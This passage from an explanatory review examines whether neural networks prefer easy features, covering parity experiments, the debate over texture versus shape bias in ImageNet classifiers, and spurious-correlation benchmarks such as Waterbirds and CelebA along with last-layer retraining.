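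Networks favored shortcuts in a harder test, where five short parities were each right 60% of the time and one longer parity was always right. With 8,000 examples, both the fully connected network and the transformer struggled to use the longer parity once it had 10 or more bits. When the short parities had only 2 bits each, both networks struggled only when the longer one had 14. An unlimited supply of new examples improved the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse, even though Paren had trained both for 100,000 steps.

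In general, wrong labels hurt the transformer less than the fully connected network, and longer strings hurt the transformer more. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) also finds that transformers respond to noise differently from LSTMs, an older type of network. It attributes the transformers' behaviour to a bias towards functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit changes. Two architectures can therefore rank features the same way by ease of learning but differ in how much predictivity they trade for the easier one. The size of the difference in Paren's study is hard to interpret, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings.

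### Where the measures disagree

Paren lists half a dozen definitions of a simple feature from earlier research and expects them to be highly correlated, except for specially constructed functions. The experiments include several cases in which a feature is simple by one definition but not by another.

A parity rule can have a short description and still be hard to learn. Someone who knows that the rule is a parity on half of 22 input bits only has to specify which 11 matter. There are 705,432 possibilities, so this takes less than 20 bits of information. Yet the fully connected network needed tens of thousands of examples to learn the rule. A code length based on learning would be long, correctly reflecting that difficulty. Marty and colleagues begin with the shortest possible description as their ideal, but they measure the code length for a particular learner, and the two are very different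 for parities.

Making a signal 64 times as strong does not change how many straight pieces its boundary needs, and a network of the same size can still represent the rule. Shah and colleagues' definition of simplicity would therefore give the feature the same rating as before, but Hermann and colleagues found that deep networks began to prefer it. In the DSprites experiment, whether size or shape ranks as easier depends on whether one counts weights or measures basins.

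The measures also differ in what they require and what they leave out:

| Measure | What the forecaster needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | An untrained network and labels for each feature | Predictivity |
| Smallest sufficient network | Networks of many sizes trained on each feature alone | Signal strength |
| Code length | Networks trained on growing amounts of data for each feature | Training time |
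| Signal strength or pixel area | Control over the data, or a way to measure the signal | Complexity of the rule |

These four measures are independent of the outcome, but only decodability and signal strength can be measured without first training a network. The measures agree on easy cases. For example, colour ranked as the easiest feature by decodability in Trifeature and by number of weights in DSprites, and networks relied on it in both. When features are closer in difficulty, the forecast could depend on which measure the forecaster chooses, and the sceptic objects to that freedom.

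### How close the tests come to natural data

None of these studies reports a prediction made in advance and then tested on natural data. Lovering and colleagues used sentences from artificial grammars, and Marty and colleagues added artificial colours and patterns to digits. The Waterbirds images are composites, and in that study the researchers first inferred the background's availability from the result.

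Two other lines of work come closer. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites a finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts their gender bias when they classify biographies or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Extractability here predicts how strongly models will use one feature, but not which of several competing features they will rely on. The measure in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* is meant for realistic datasets, but researchers have to supply the labels that each candidate feature would assign, so they must already suspect the shortcut.

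Scimeca and colleagues repeated their card-sorting test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by ethnicity, gender and age. All three architectures preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, and the basins of attraction had the same order. Scimeca and colleagues did not report how many weights each feature needed, so there was no prior measure to compare with this order. The networks also classified new photographs of the same mix perfectly, which none of the three features could fully explain. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were using another, unlabelled feature, which a forecaster could have missed even after ranking the three labelled ones correctly.

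## Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, and no experimenter added a shortcut to it or controlled how easy its features are to learn. The best-known shortcut in networks trained on it is classifying by texture, such as the pattern of an animal's coat, where people would use shape. If ease of learning explains this texture bias, texture should be easier to learn than shape. Researchers have tried to measure whether it is, and since 2025 they have also disputed whether the bias exists.

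### What researchers expected

In the mid-2010s, the usual view was that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by their shapes. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described layers that recognise parts of familiar objects and later layers that combine these parts into wholes. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that year that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this view the shape hypothesis and listed the evidence for it. For example, Kubilius and colleagues had compared networks with people in many experiments and concluded that the networks' representations of shape reflect human perception. Ritter and colleagues had found in 2017 that networks, like children, give shape more weight than colour,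 although this doesn't show how they weigh shape against texture.

Other findings suggested that networks rely on texture. In 2015, Gatys and colleagues summarised a network's internal activity with statistics that describe texture but not layout. A linear classifier given only these statistics did almost as well on ImageNet as the original network. In 2016, Ballester and de Araújo found that networks were bad at recognising sketches, which have outlines but no texture.

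Brendel and Bethge then built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image and no long-range spatial relationships. A BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In December 2018, Baker and colleagues published a paper whose title is its conclusion: *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*.

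These findings showed that texture predicts ImageNet labels well, and anyone who knew the earlier ones could have named texture as a likely shortcut. But that forecast would have been based on how predictive texture is, not on any evidence of how easy it is to learn. The principle that networks prefer easy features gave little guidance alone, because it could have favoured either texture or shape, as in the example of the zebra and the giraffe. The more common expectation, that networks would use shape, was wrong on the test that Geirhos and colleagues devised.

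### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture for an animal was usually a patch of skin or fur, and the texture for a man-made object was often many copies of the object side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then combined the two sets into 1,280 conflict images using style transfer, a method that repaints one picture in the texture of another.

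One of these images shows a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability and the conflict image "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability.

Ten people saw the same images briefly and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Of the images they classified by either shape or texture, they classified 95.9% by shape. This share, called shape bias, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

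The shape bias score excludes answers that match neither the shape's class nor the texture's class. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 that named the shape in 11.7% of conflict images and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%, but it named neither in the remaining 40% of images.

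Geirhos and colleagues had also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But a network trained on photographs might fail on drawings merely because they look unfamiliar. Conflict images look more like photographs, so unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the results on them.

### Retraining on paintings

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks could learn to use shape instead by making texture useless for classification. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, mostly preserving the outlines of objects, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

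The repainted pictures were harder to classify. ResNet-50's top-five accuracy on them was 79.0%, and that of the BagNet with 9-pixel patches was only 10.0%, which confirms that repainting had removed most of the useful local clues. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures still scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while one trained on photographs scored 16.4% on repainted pictures. The 82.6% is less surprising given that the network trained on repainted pictures started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

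Geirhos and colleagues concluded that texture bias comes from the ImageNet data, not from the design of the networks. They suggested that it may be a shortcut, since training does little to make a network learn other features when textures are enough to classify the images. They also suggested that textures may be easier to classify than shapes, but they proposed this ease explanation after seeing the result and had not measured ease. The repainted pictures can't be used to measure it, because repainting changed how well texture predicts the label.

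### Large letters made of small letters

Hermann and colleagues directly measured how easily networks learn shape and texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the shape or the texture in images labeled with both, and compared how much data and training each task required.

They used three sets of images. The first was the conflict images. The second was photographs with added noise, fog or blur, where the kind of corruption counted as the texture. The third was Navon figures, which the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s. Each shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as a large H made of small S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. In the shape task, the test images used small letters that the network had not seen in training, and in the texture task they used new large letters.

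The Navon figures allow the fairest comparison, because shape and texture are the same 26 letters at two sizes and the best possible error rate is the same for both tasks. Both networks learned the large letters (shape) at least as accurately as the small ones (texture), and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large ones. Networks could also learn shape on the other two sets, but nobody knows how much of each feature can be recovered from those images.

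A BagNet with 17-pixel patches did better on texture than on shape for both the Navon figures and the conflict images. The test can therefore show either feature to be easier, and which one is easier depends on the architecture.

These results count against the simple explanation that ordinary convolutional networks use texture because it is easier for them. When the two features did not compete, texture was no easier than shape, and in the untrained networks of the previous section it was also harder to decode. The measure of ease does not depend on what networks do on ImageNet, and the result could have supported this explanation. The weakest step in the argument is generalising from letters to photographs. A small letter used as texture is itself a shape, and a network might find fur much easier to recognise than a small S.

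Networks trained on ImageNet also retained information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear decoders on the last convolutional layers of such networks and tested them on conflict images. The decoders for AlexNet identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. Those for ResNet-50 identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. Decoders can also recover shape from untrained networks, so these results show only that training had not erased it. Shape was harder to decode in later layers, which suggests that the final layers discard some of the information.

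### Cropping, colour and noise

Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause of the bias in how networks are trained on ImageNet. In the standard method, each training image is a random crop covering 8% to 100% of a photograph's area, scaled to a fixed size. If all areas in that range are equally likely, about 46% of crops show less than half of the picture. A crop of a cat's flank shows fur but little of the outline. Hermann and colleagues therefore expected random crops to make shape a less reliable clue, and compared them with centre crops.

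| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

The forecast was right about the direction for all four networks on natural photographs, though every network still favoured texture. But it was based on how predictive the features were rather than how easy they were.

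Other changes to the training images had larger effects when combined. Each row of the next table adds one change to the recipe in the row above. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained with random crops.

| Training recipe | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
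| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion, blur and noise | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network gave the shape label more than three times as often as the first, so its higher shape bias does not come only from giving the texture label less often. Colour distortion, blur and noise together nearly doubled the shape bias and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Most of the accuracy loss came later, from the larger crops and the last two changes.

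The lower accuracy suggests that texture is useful on ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues note that the dataset includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, which a network would have to tell apart by texture. So some reliance on texture, like some reliance on surgical ink, is not evidence that networks prefer easy features.

The training task also affected shape bias. AlexNet's shape bias was 47.0% when it had learned its features by predicting how far an image had been rotated, compared with 29.8% when it had learned them from class labels. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism that transformers use, changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the training data matter most.

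A defender of the ease account could reply that cropping also changes which feature is easy. A network that seldom sees a whole outline has fewer examples to learn it from and must recognise fragments at varying magnifications. Texture might therefore be the easier feature on cropped photographs, while blur and noise might make it harder to learn by degrading fine detail. If so, the experiment with letters measured ease under the wrong conditions, because it used whole images. Consistent with this reply, Inception-ResNet v2 named the texture of conflict images most often very early in its ImageNet training and less often later, although this happened with both kinds of crop.

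Someone could test the reply by training networks to name either shapes or textures, with and without random cropping, and comparing how quickly they learn. The test would need care, because a crop that leaves out the outline makes shape less predictive as well as harder to learn. Without such a test, using the reply to defend the principle means redefining "easy" after the result is known, which is the sceptic's complaint.

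### Preferring texture and relying on it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding itself. They make three criticisms of the experiment with conflict images:

1. The textures carry other information, including colours and pieces of outline. A texture made of many bottles, for example, contains the shapes of bottles.
2. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Because convolutional networks add up evidence from all over an image, this gives the texture class a stronger signal than the shape class.
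3. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

There is also evidence that people could hardly recognise the textures. Geirhos and colleagues asked another group to answer by texture, and Hermann and colleagues calculated that this group was right 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Part of the 95.9% human shape bias may therefore reflect people's inability to identify the textures.

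Burgert and colleagues also distinguish a network's preference when features conflict from its reliance on a feature in ordinary images. A network can prefer texture in every conflict without needing it to classify ordinary images correctly. Suppose a network gives each class 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape, and a class that matches neither never gets more than 1. It will classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, by 3 points to 2. But if someone removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points, more than any other class.

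To measure reliance on each feature, Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter that tends to preserve edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same pictures by clicking on written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and the networks kept.

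| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. They also found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than networks trained on ordinary photographs, and that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. This fits the view that the training data determines which features a network relies on.

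However, the 80% and 28% results came from treatments of different strengths. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy further. The gap between texture and local shape also appeared in a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, although smoothing did more damage there. Networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape disrupted.

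Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A 6 × 6 grid produces squares about 37 pixels wide, so the shuffle destroys every pattern larger than that. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include small shapes. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape could count as texture under that definition. Both studies are compatible with the claim that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends more on local detail than people do.

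### Other ways to remove a feature

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) also weakened one feature at a time and got the opposite order. To remove texture, they spread colours along edges but hardly across them for 16,384 steps, which flattens surfaces and keeps outlines. To disrupt shape, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same picture. ResNet-101 correctly classified 98.9% of the original pictures, 32.6% of those without texture and 84.8% of those with disrupted shape.

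The cells were on average about as large as the squares of a 6 × 6 grid, so the size of the pieces does not explain why one shuffle was so much more damaging. The networks and the scoring also differed. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its probability was above 50%, but under the more usual rule of taking the most likely class, their basic ResNet-50 still kept only 36% of its accuracy. The straight seams of a grid might also reduce accuracy more than irregular ones do. Whatever the cause, whether a network seems to rely more on shape or on texture depends on how the experimenter removes them.

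The ranking of networks is more stable. Across 43 models, the shape bias that Heinert and colleagues computed from their altered pictures had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the shape bias from conflict images. Conflict images therefore still show which of two networks relies more on shape, even if a score of 50% does not mean that a network relies equally on shape and texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, accept many of the criticisms of conflict images. In their survey, people recognised the shape in 78% of conflict images and the texture in only 42%. They also object to the shape-bias score, because a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%.

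They also object that the usual test restricts a network's answers to a few classes, although it learned 1,000. With the restriction, convolutional networks identified on average 20% of shapes and 30% of textures. With all the classes available, they identified 4% and 21%. The restriction inflates both figures, as Kim and colleagues argue, but it does not create the preference for texture. The averages correspond to a shape bias of 40% with the restriction and only 16% without it.

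Kim and colleagues made a test from 6,000 pictures that each show either shape or texture, but not both. White contours on black show the shapes of objects such as hourglasses, and rearranged patches show the textures of things such as strawberries. For each picture, they recorded how high the network ranked the right class among all its classes. On this test, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. This supports Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but the score may be near 0.5 partly because Kim and colleagues chose classes and pictures that networks can recognise by the intended feature.

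They also criticise Burgert and colleagues' measure because it did not detect the expected shift towards shape in networks whose training was meant to encourage it, whereas the new test did. This argument assumes that such training works as intended.

*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) looked for texture bias in unaltered photographs. The researchers showed networks pictures of isolated textures and recorded which objects the networks predicted, such as honeycombs for a certain pattern. Of the photographs that networks confidently misclassified, over 90% were found to contain a texture not typical of the true class. This is limited evidence that texture caused the errors, because the method identifies the texture in a photograph by comparing the network's prediction for it with its predictions for the isolated textures. If a network misclassifies a lizard as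 a honeycomb, the method will tend to find a honeycomb-like texture in the photograph whatever caused the error. The method does detect something visible, since people choosing among four textures agreed with it 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Newer and larger models

More recent models generally have a higher shape bias on the conflict images than the networks of 2018, but they are still far below the human figure. The table gives some of the scores Heinert and colleagues reported, with each model's accuracy on their altered pictures. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned to match images with text, and the other models in the table are image classifiers.

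| Model | Type | Shape bias on conflict images | Accuracy without texture | Accuracy with shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 18.1% | 32.6% | 84.8% |
| ConvNeXt L | Convolutional | 34.8% | 83.8% | 96.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 45.5% | 69.9% | 93.1% |
| EVA02 L | Transformer | 54.2% | 92.1% | 98.8% |
| CLIP RN101 | Convolutional, with text | 24.6% | 60.5% | 77.6% |
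| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Transformer, with text | 56.4% | 79.9% | 75.8% |
| SigLIP-base | Transformer, with text | 47.8% | 82.9% | 81.6% |

These models differ in size, architecture and training data, so the table can't show the effect of scale alone. The convolutional version of CLIP scored only 24.6%, so training with text was not enough to produce a high score. EVA02 L illustrates the difference between preference and reliance. Its shape bias is close to one half, and it classifies over 90% of pictures correctly when either feature is weakened. The models in the table date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores may not hold for the multimodal systems in use at the end of 2026.

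Studies from 2026 report similar shifts. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* found that adding language guidance during training moved image classifiers from texture towards shape on a small set of conflict images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* reports that models that learn to generate images lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in every OpenCLIP and DINOv2 model they tested, although the conflict images showed no clear preference for two of the three OpenCLIP models.

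A model with a higher shape bias is not necessarily better at recognising shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly, which would happen about 1% of the time if it guessed among the nine categories. Ignoring texture does not help, because the two pictures contain the same patches.

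Training on stylized pictures or adversarial examples greatly raised networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across the 86 models, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the score. Two transformers of the same design had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but very different scores. The one trained on class labels had 76.4% accuracy and got 23.6% of the pairs right. The other, a SigLIP model trained with text, had 75.0% accuracy and got 77.8% of the pairs right.

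## Benchmarks with built-in spurious features

In some benchmarks, unlike in ImageNet, the makers build in a spurious feature and control how often it matches the label. Makers who want networks to fail will tend to choose a shortcut they expect networks to learn, so a failure may reflect that choice more than a general preference for easy features.

### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with a collection of bird photographs that marks exactly which pixels belong to the bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake or a forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind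 of bird got the matching background. In the test set, half did. *SAGE* (2026) lists the number of images in each group:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A rule that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240. Land is a stronger clue than water, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds on water by less than 6 to 1. Even an ideal classifier would therefore need strong evidence from the bird itself before calling a bird in a forest a waterbird.

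Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

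The network clearly used the background, but it also used other features, because a network that relied on the background alone would have scored 0% in the worst group. Someone who predicted total reliance on the background would have identified the right shortcut but overestimated its strength.

How strongly a network relies on the background also depends on how it is trained. After a single pass through the training set, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and average accuracy was 93.8%, close to what classifying by background alone would give. This fits the idea that networks learn the easy feature first. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same pretrained architecture with eight combinations of settings and got worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5%. The lowest came from a run with a stronger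 penalty on large weights. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%. A forecast of how much a network will rely on the background is therefore of little use unless it specifies the pretraining and the training settings.

### Hair colour, negation and toxic comments

The other standard benchmarks use correlations that were already in the data. In CelebA, researchers chose blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature from the dataset's recorded attributes.

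In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that these sentences alone often revealed the label. Words such as "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction. In CivilComments, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included in their *WILDS* collection, the task is to identify toxic online comments. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim".

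These correlations are much weaker than the one in Waterbirds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measure the strength of a correlation with normalised mutual information:

strength = 2 × I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

Here, I(A; Y) is the number of bits that the spurious feature A reveals about the label Y, and each H is the number of bits needed to specify A or Y on its own. The result is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for perfectly matched ones. Applying the formula to the published group sizes gives these values:

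| Benchmark | Spurious feature | Designed or found | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | Designed | 0.67 |
| CelebA | Gender | Found | 0.11 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | Found | 0.04 |
| CivilComments | Any of the eight identities | Found | 0.02 |

In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Someone who knew only a person's gender would do best to answer "not blond" every time, so gender alone is not a useful shortcut. It can still change the best guess when the hair colour is unclear. In MultiNLI, 76% of the second sentences with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of second sentences contain one.

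Poor worst-group accuracy on these datasets can also occur simply because one label is rare. When Yang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people from CelebA, without using gender labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 74.1%. Much of the apparent reliance on gender may therefore be a tendency to predict "not blond" in uncertain cases.

### Retraining only the last layer

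The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. A network could therefore fail on the exceptions because its earlier layers never learned to recognise waterbirds, or because its last layer gives the background too much weight.

To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks normally, discarded the last layer and froze the rest. They then trained a new last layer on held-out data with the same number of examples from every group. The smallest groups in the held-out Waterbirds data have 133 images, so each new layer learned from 532 images across the four groups. They trained the new layer ten times on different random selections and averaged the weights. The image networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and the text models were pretrained copies of BERT.

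| Benchmark | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On the image benchmarks, the new layer closed most of the gap between worst-group and average accuracy. The gains on text were smaller. The Waterbirds result was slightly better than the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues had reached by training the whole network to do well on its worst group. Their method requires group labels for every training image.

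Another test supports the same explanation. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images got 93.7% right in its worst group, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey. They also found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a gull adds 2 points for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird", although it would classify the gull correctly against grey. Reducing the weight on the background fixes the error without teaching the network anything new about gulls.

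On Waterbirds, the network seems to have learned the core feature largely during pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, and fitted a new last layer on Waterbirds without changing the other layers. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. When they instead trained a network on Waterbirds without pretraining, fitting a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%.

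CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training can teach a network the core feature despite a shortcut. It has 34 times as many training images, and in a network that wasn't pretrained, replacing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. In a small network trained from scratch on coloured digits, where colour matched the label 99.5% of the time, replacing the last layer raised it from 0% to 80.4%. But decoders can extract some features even from untrained networks, so part of that improvement may not depend on what the network learned in training.

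These results fit one reading of "networks prefer easy features", that a network learns both the easy feature and the intended one but gives the easy one too much weight, as in the worked example of gradient starvation. They count against the stronger reading, that an easy feature generally stops the network from learning the intended one. The stacked pictures of digits and vehicles are an exception. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the vehicle well from the trained network, but they could once the digit and the label disagreed in 1% of the pictures.

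The last layer also accounts for only part of texture bias. Retraining only that layer of a ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet photographs raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

Later studies both support and qualify the last-layer explanation. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from methods designed to prevent shortcuts, and that feature quality depends heavily on architecture and pretraining. But *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that layers throughout the network contribute to shortcut learning. The early layers mostly add information about the spurious feature, while the deep layers mostly lose information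 about the core feature, which a new last layer can't restore.

### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

If all these benchmarks measured reliance on spurious features, a remedy that works on one should usually work on the others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using results published by Yang and colleagues. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

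That reversal depends on the setting. In Yang and colleagues' results for training without group labels, last-layer retraining scores highest on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. The NICO++ score has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and two other methods, including ordinary training, score within that distance of it.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

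1. Ordinary training does worse on some groups than on others.
2. Different remedies get different scores.
3. The benchmark ranks remedies much as similar benchmarks do.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much harder the spurious feature makes the task. They train one network in the ordinary way and another that gives extra weight to small groups. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

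K = log (probability under the reweighted network / probability under the ordinary network)

K is high when discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.01 for ImageNetBG, a test of image backgrounds, and −0.15 for MultiNLI. As a check, Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Its K was also 1.32.

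ImageNetBG failed all three requirements, and MultiNLI failed the third. The MultiNLI result is less certain because K values from BERT and ResNet-50 are not comparable, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, and CivilComments was the only other text benchmark in the study.

Yang and colleagues reached a related conclusion by training over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. They classify MultiNLI and CivilComments as cases of imbalance, where some attributes or labels are rare, rather than spurious correlation. Rebalancing the data used to train the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those where one label was rare, but made no difference where an attribute was rare. A low worst-group score alone therefore does not show that a model took a shortcut.

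Researchers still use these datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) described Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments as widely used benchmarks. Recent studies of models that process both images and text often test them without training them on the benchmark. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several such models whether a picture contained a waterbird, and all of them did significantly worse when the background was misleading. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) measured worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead, and concluded that scaling alone is not enough.

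These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The models were never trained on the skewed dataset, so any correlation they rely on must come from their own, much larger training data, where nobody controlled it. *SpurLens* also warns that the pasted images may confuse models simply because they look artificial. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises the standard benchmarks for covering narrow tasks with groups that researchers know in advance, and tests models on a wider range of spurious correlations.

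### Planted shortcuts that networks ignored

The first requirement that Bell and colleagues set makes sense for comparing remedies, because a remedy can only be tested where networks take the shortcut. But it excludes every dataset in which networks could have taken a shortcut and did not, so we can't use a collection of valid benchmarks to estimate how often networks rely on planted shortcuts. For that we need experiments in which the designers' predictions could have failed, including some where they expected the network to ignore the shortcut.

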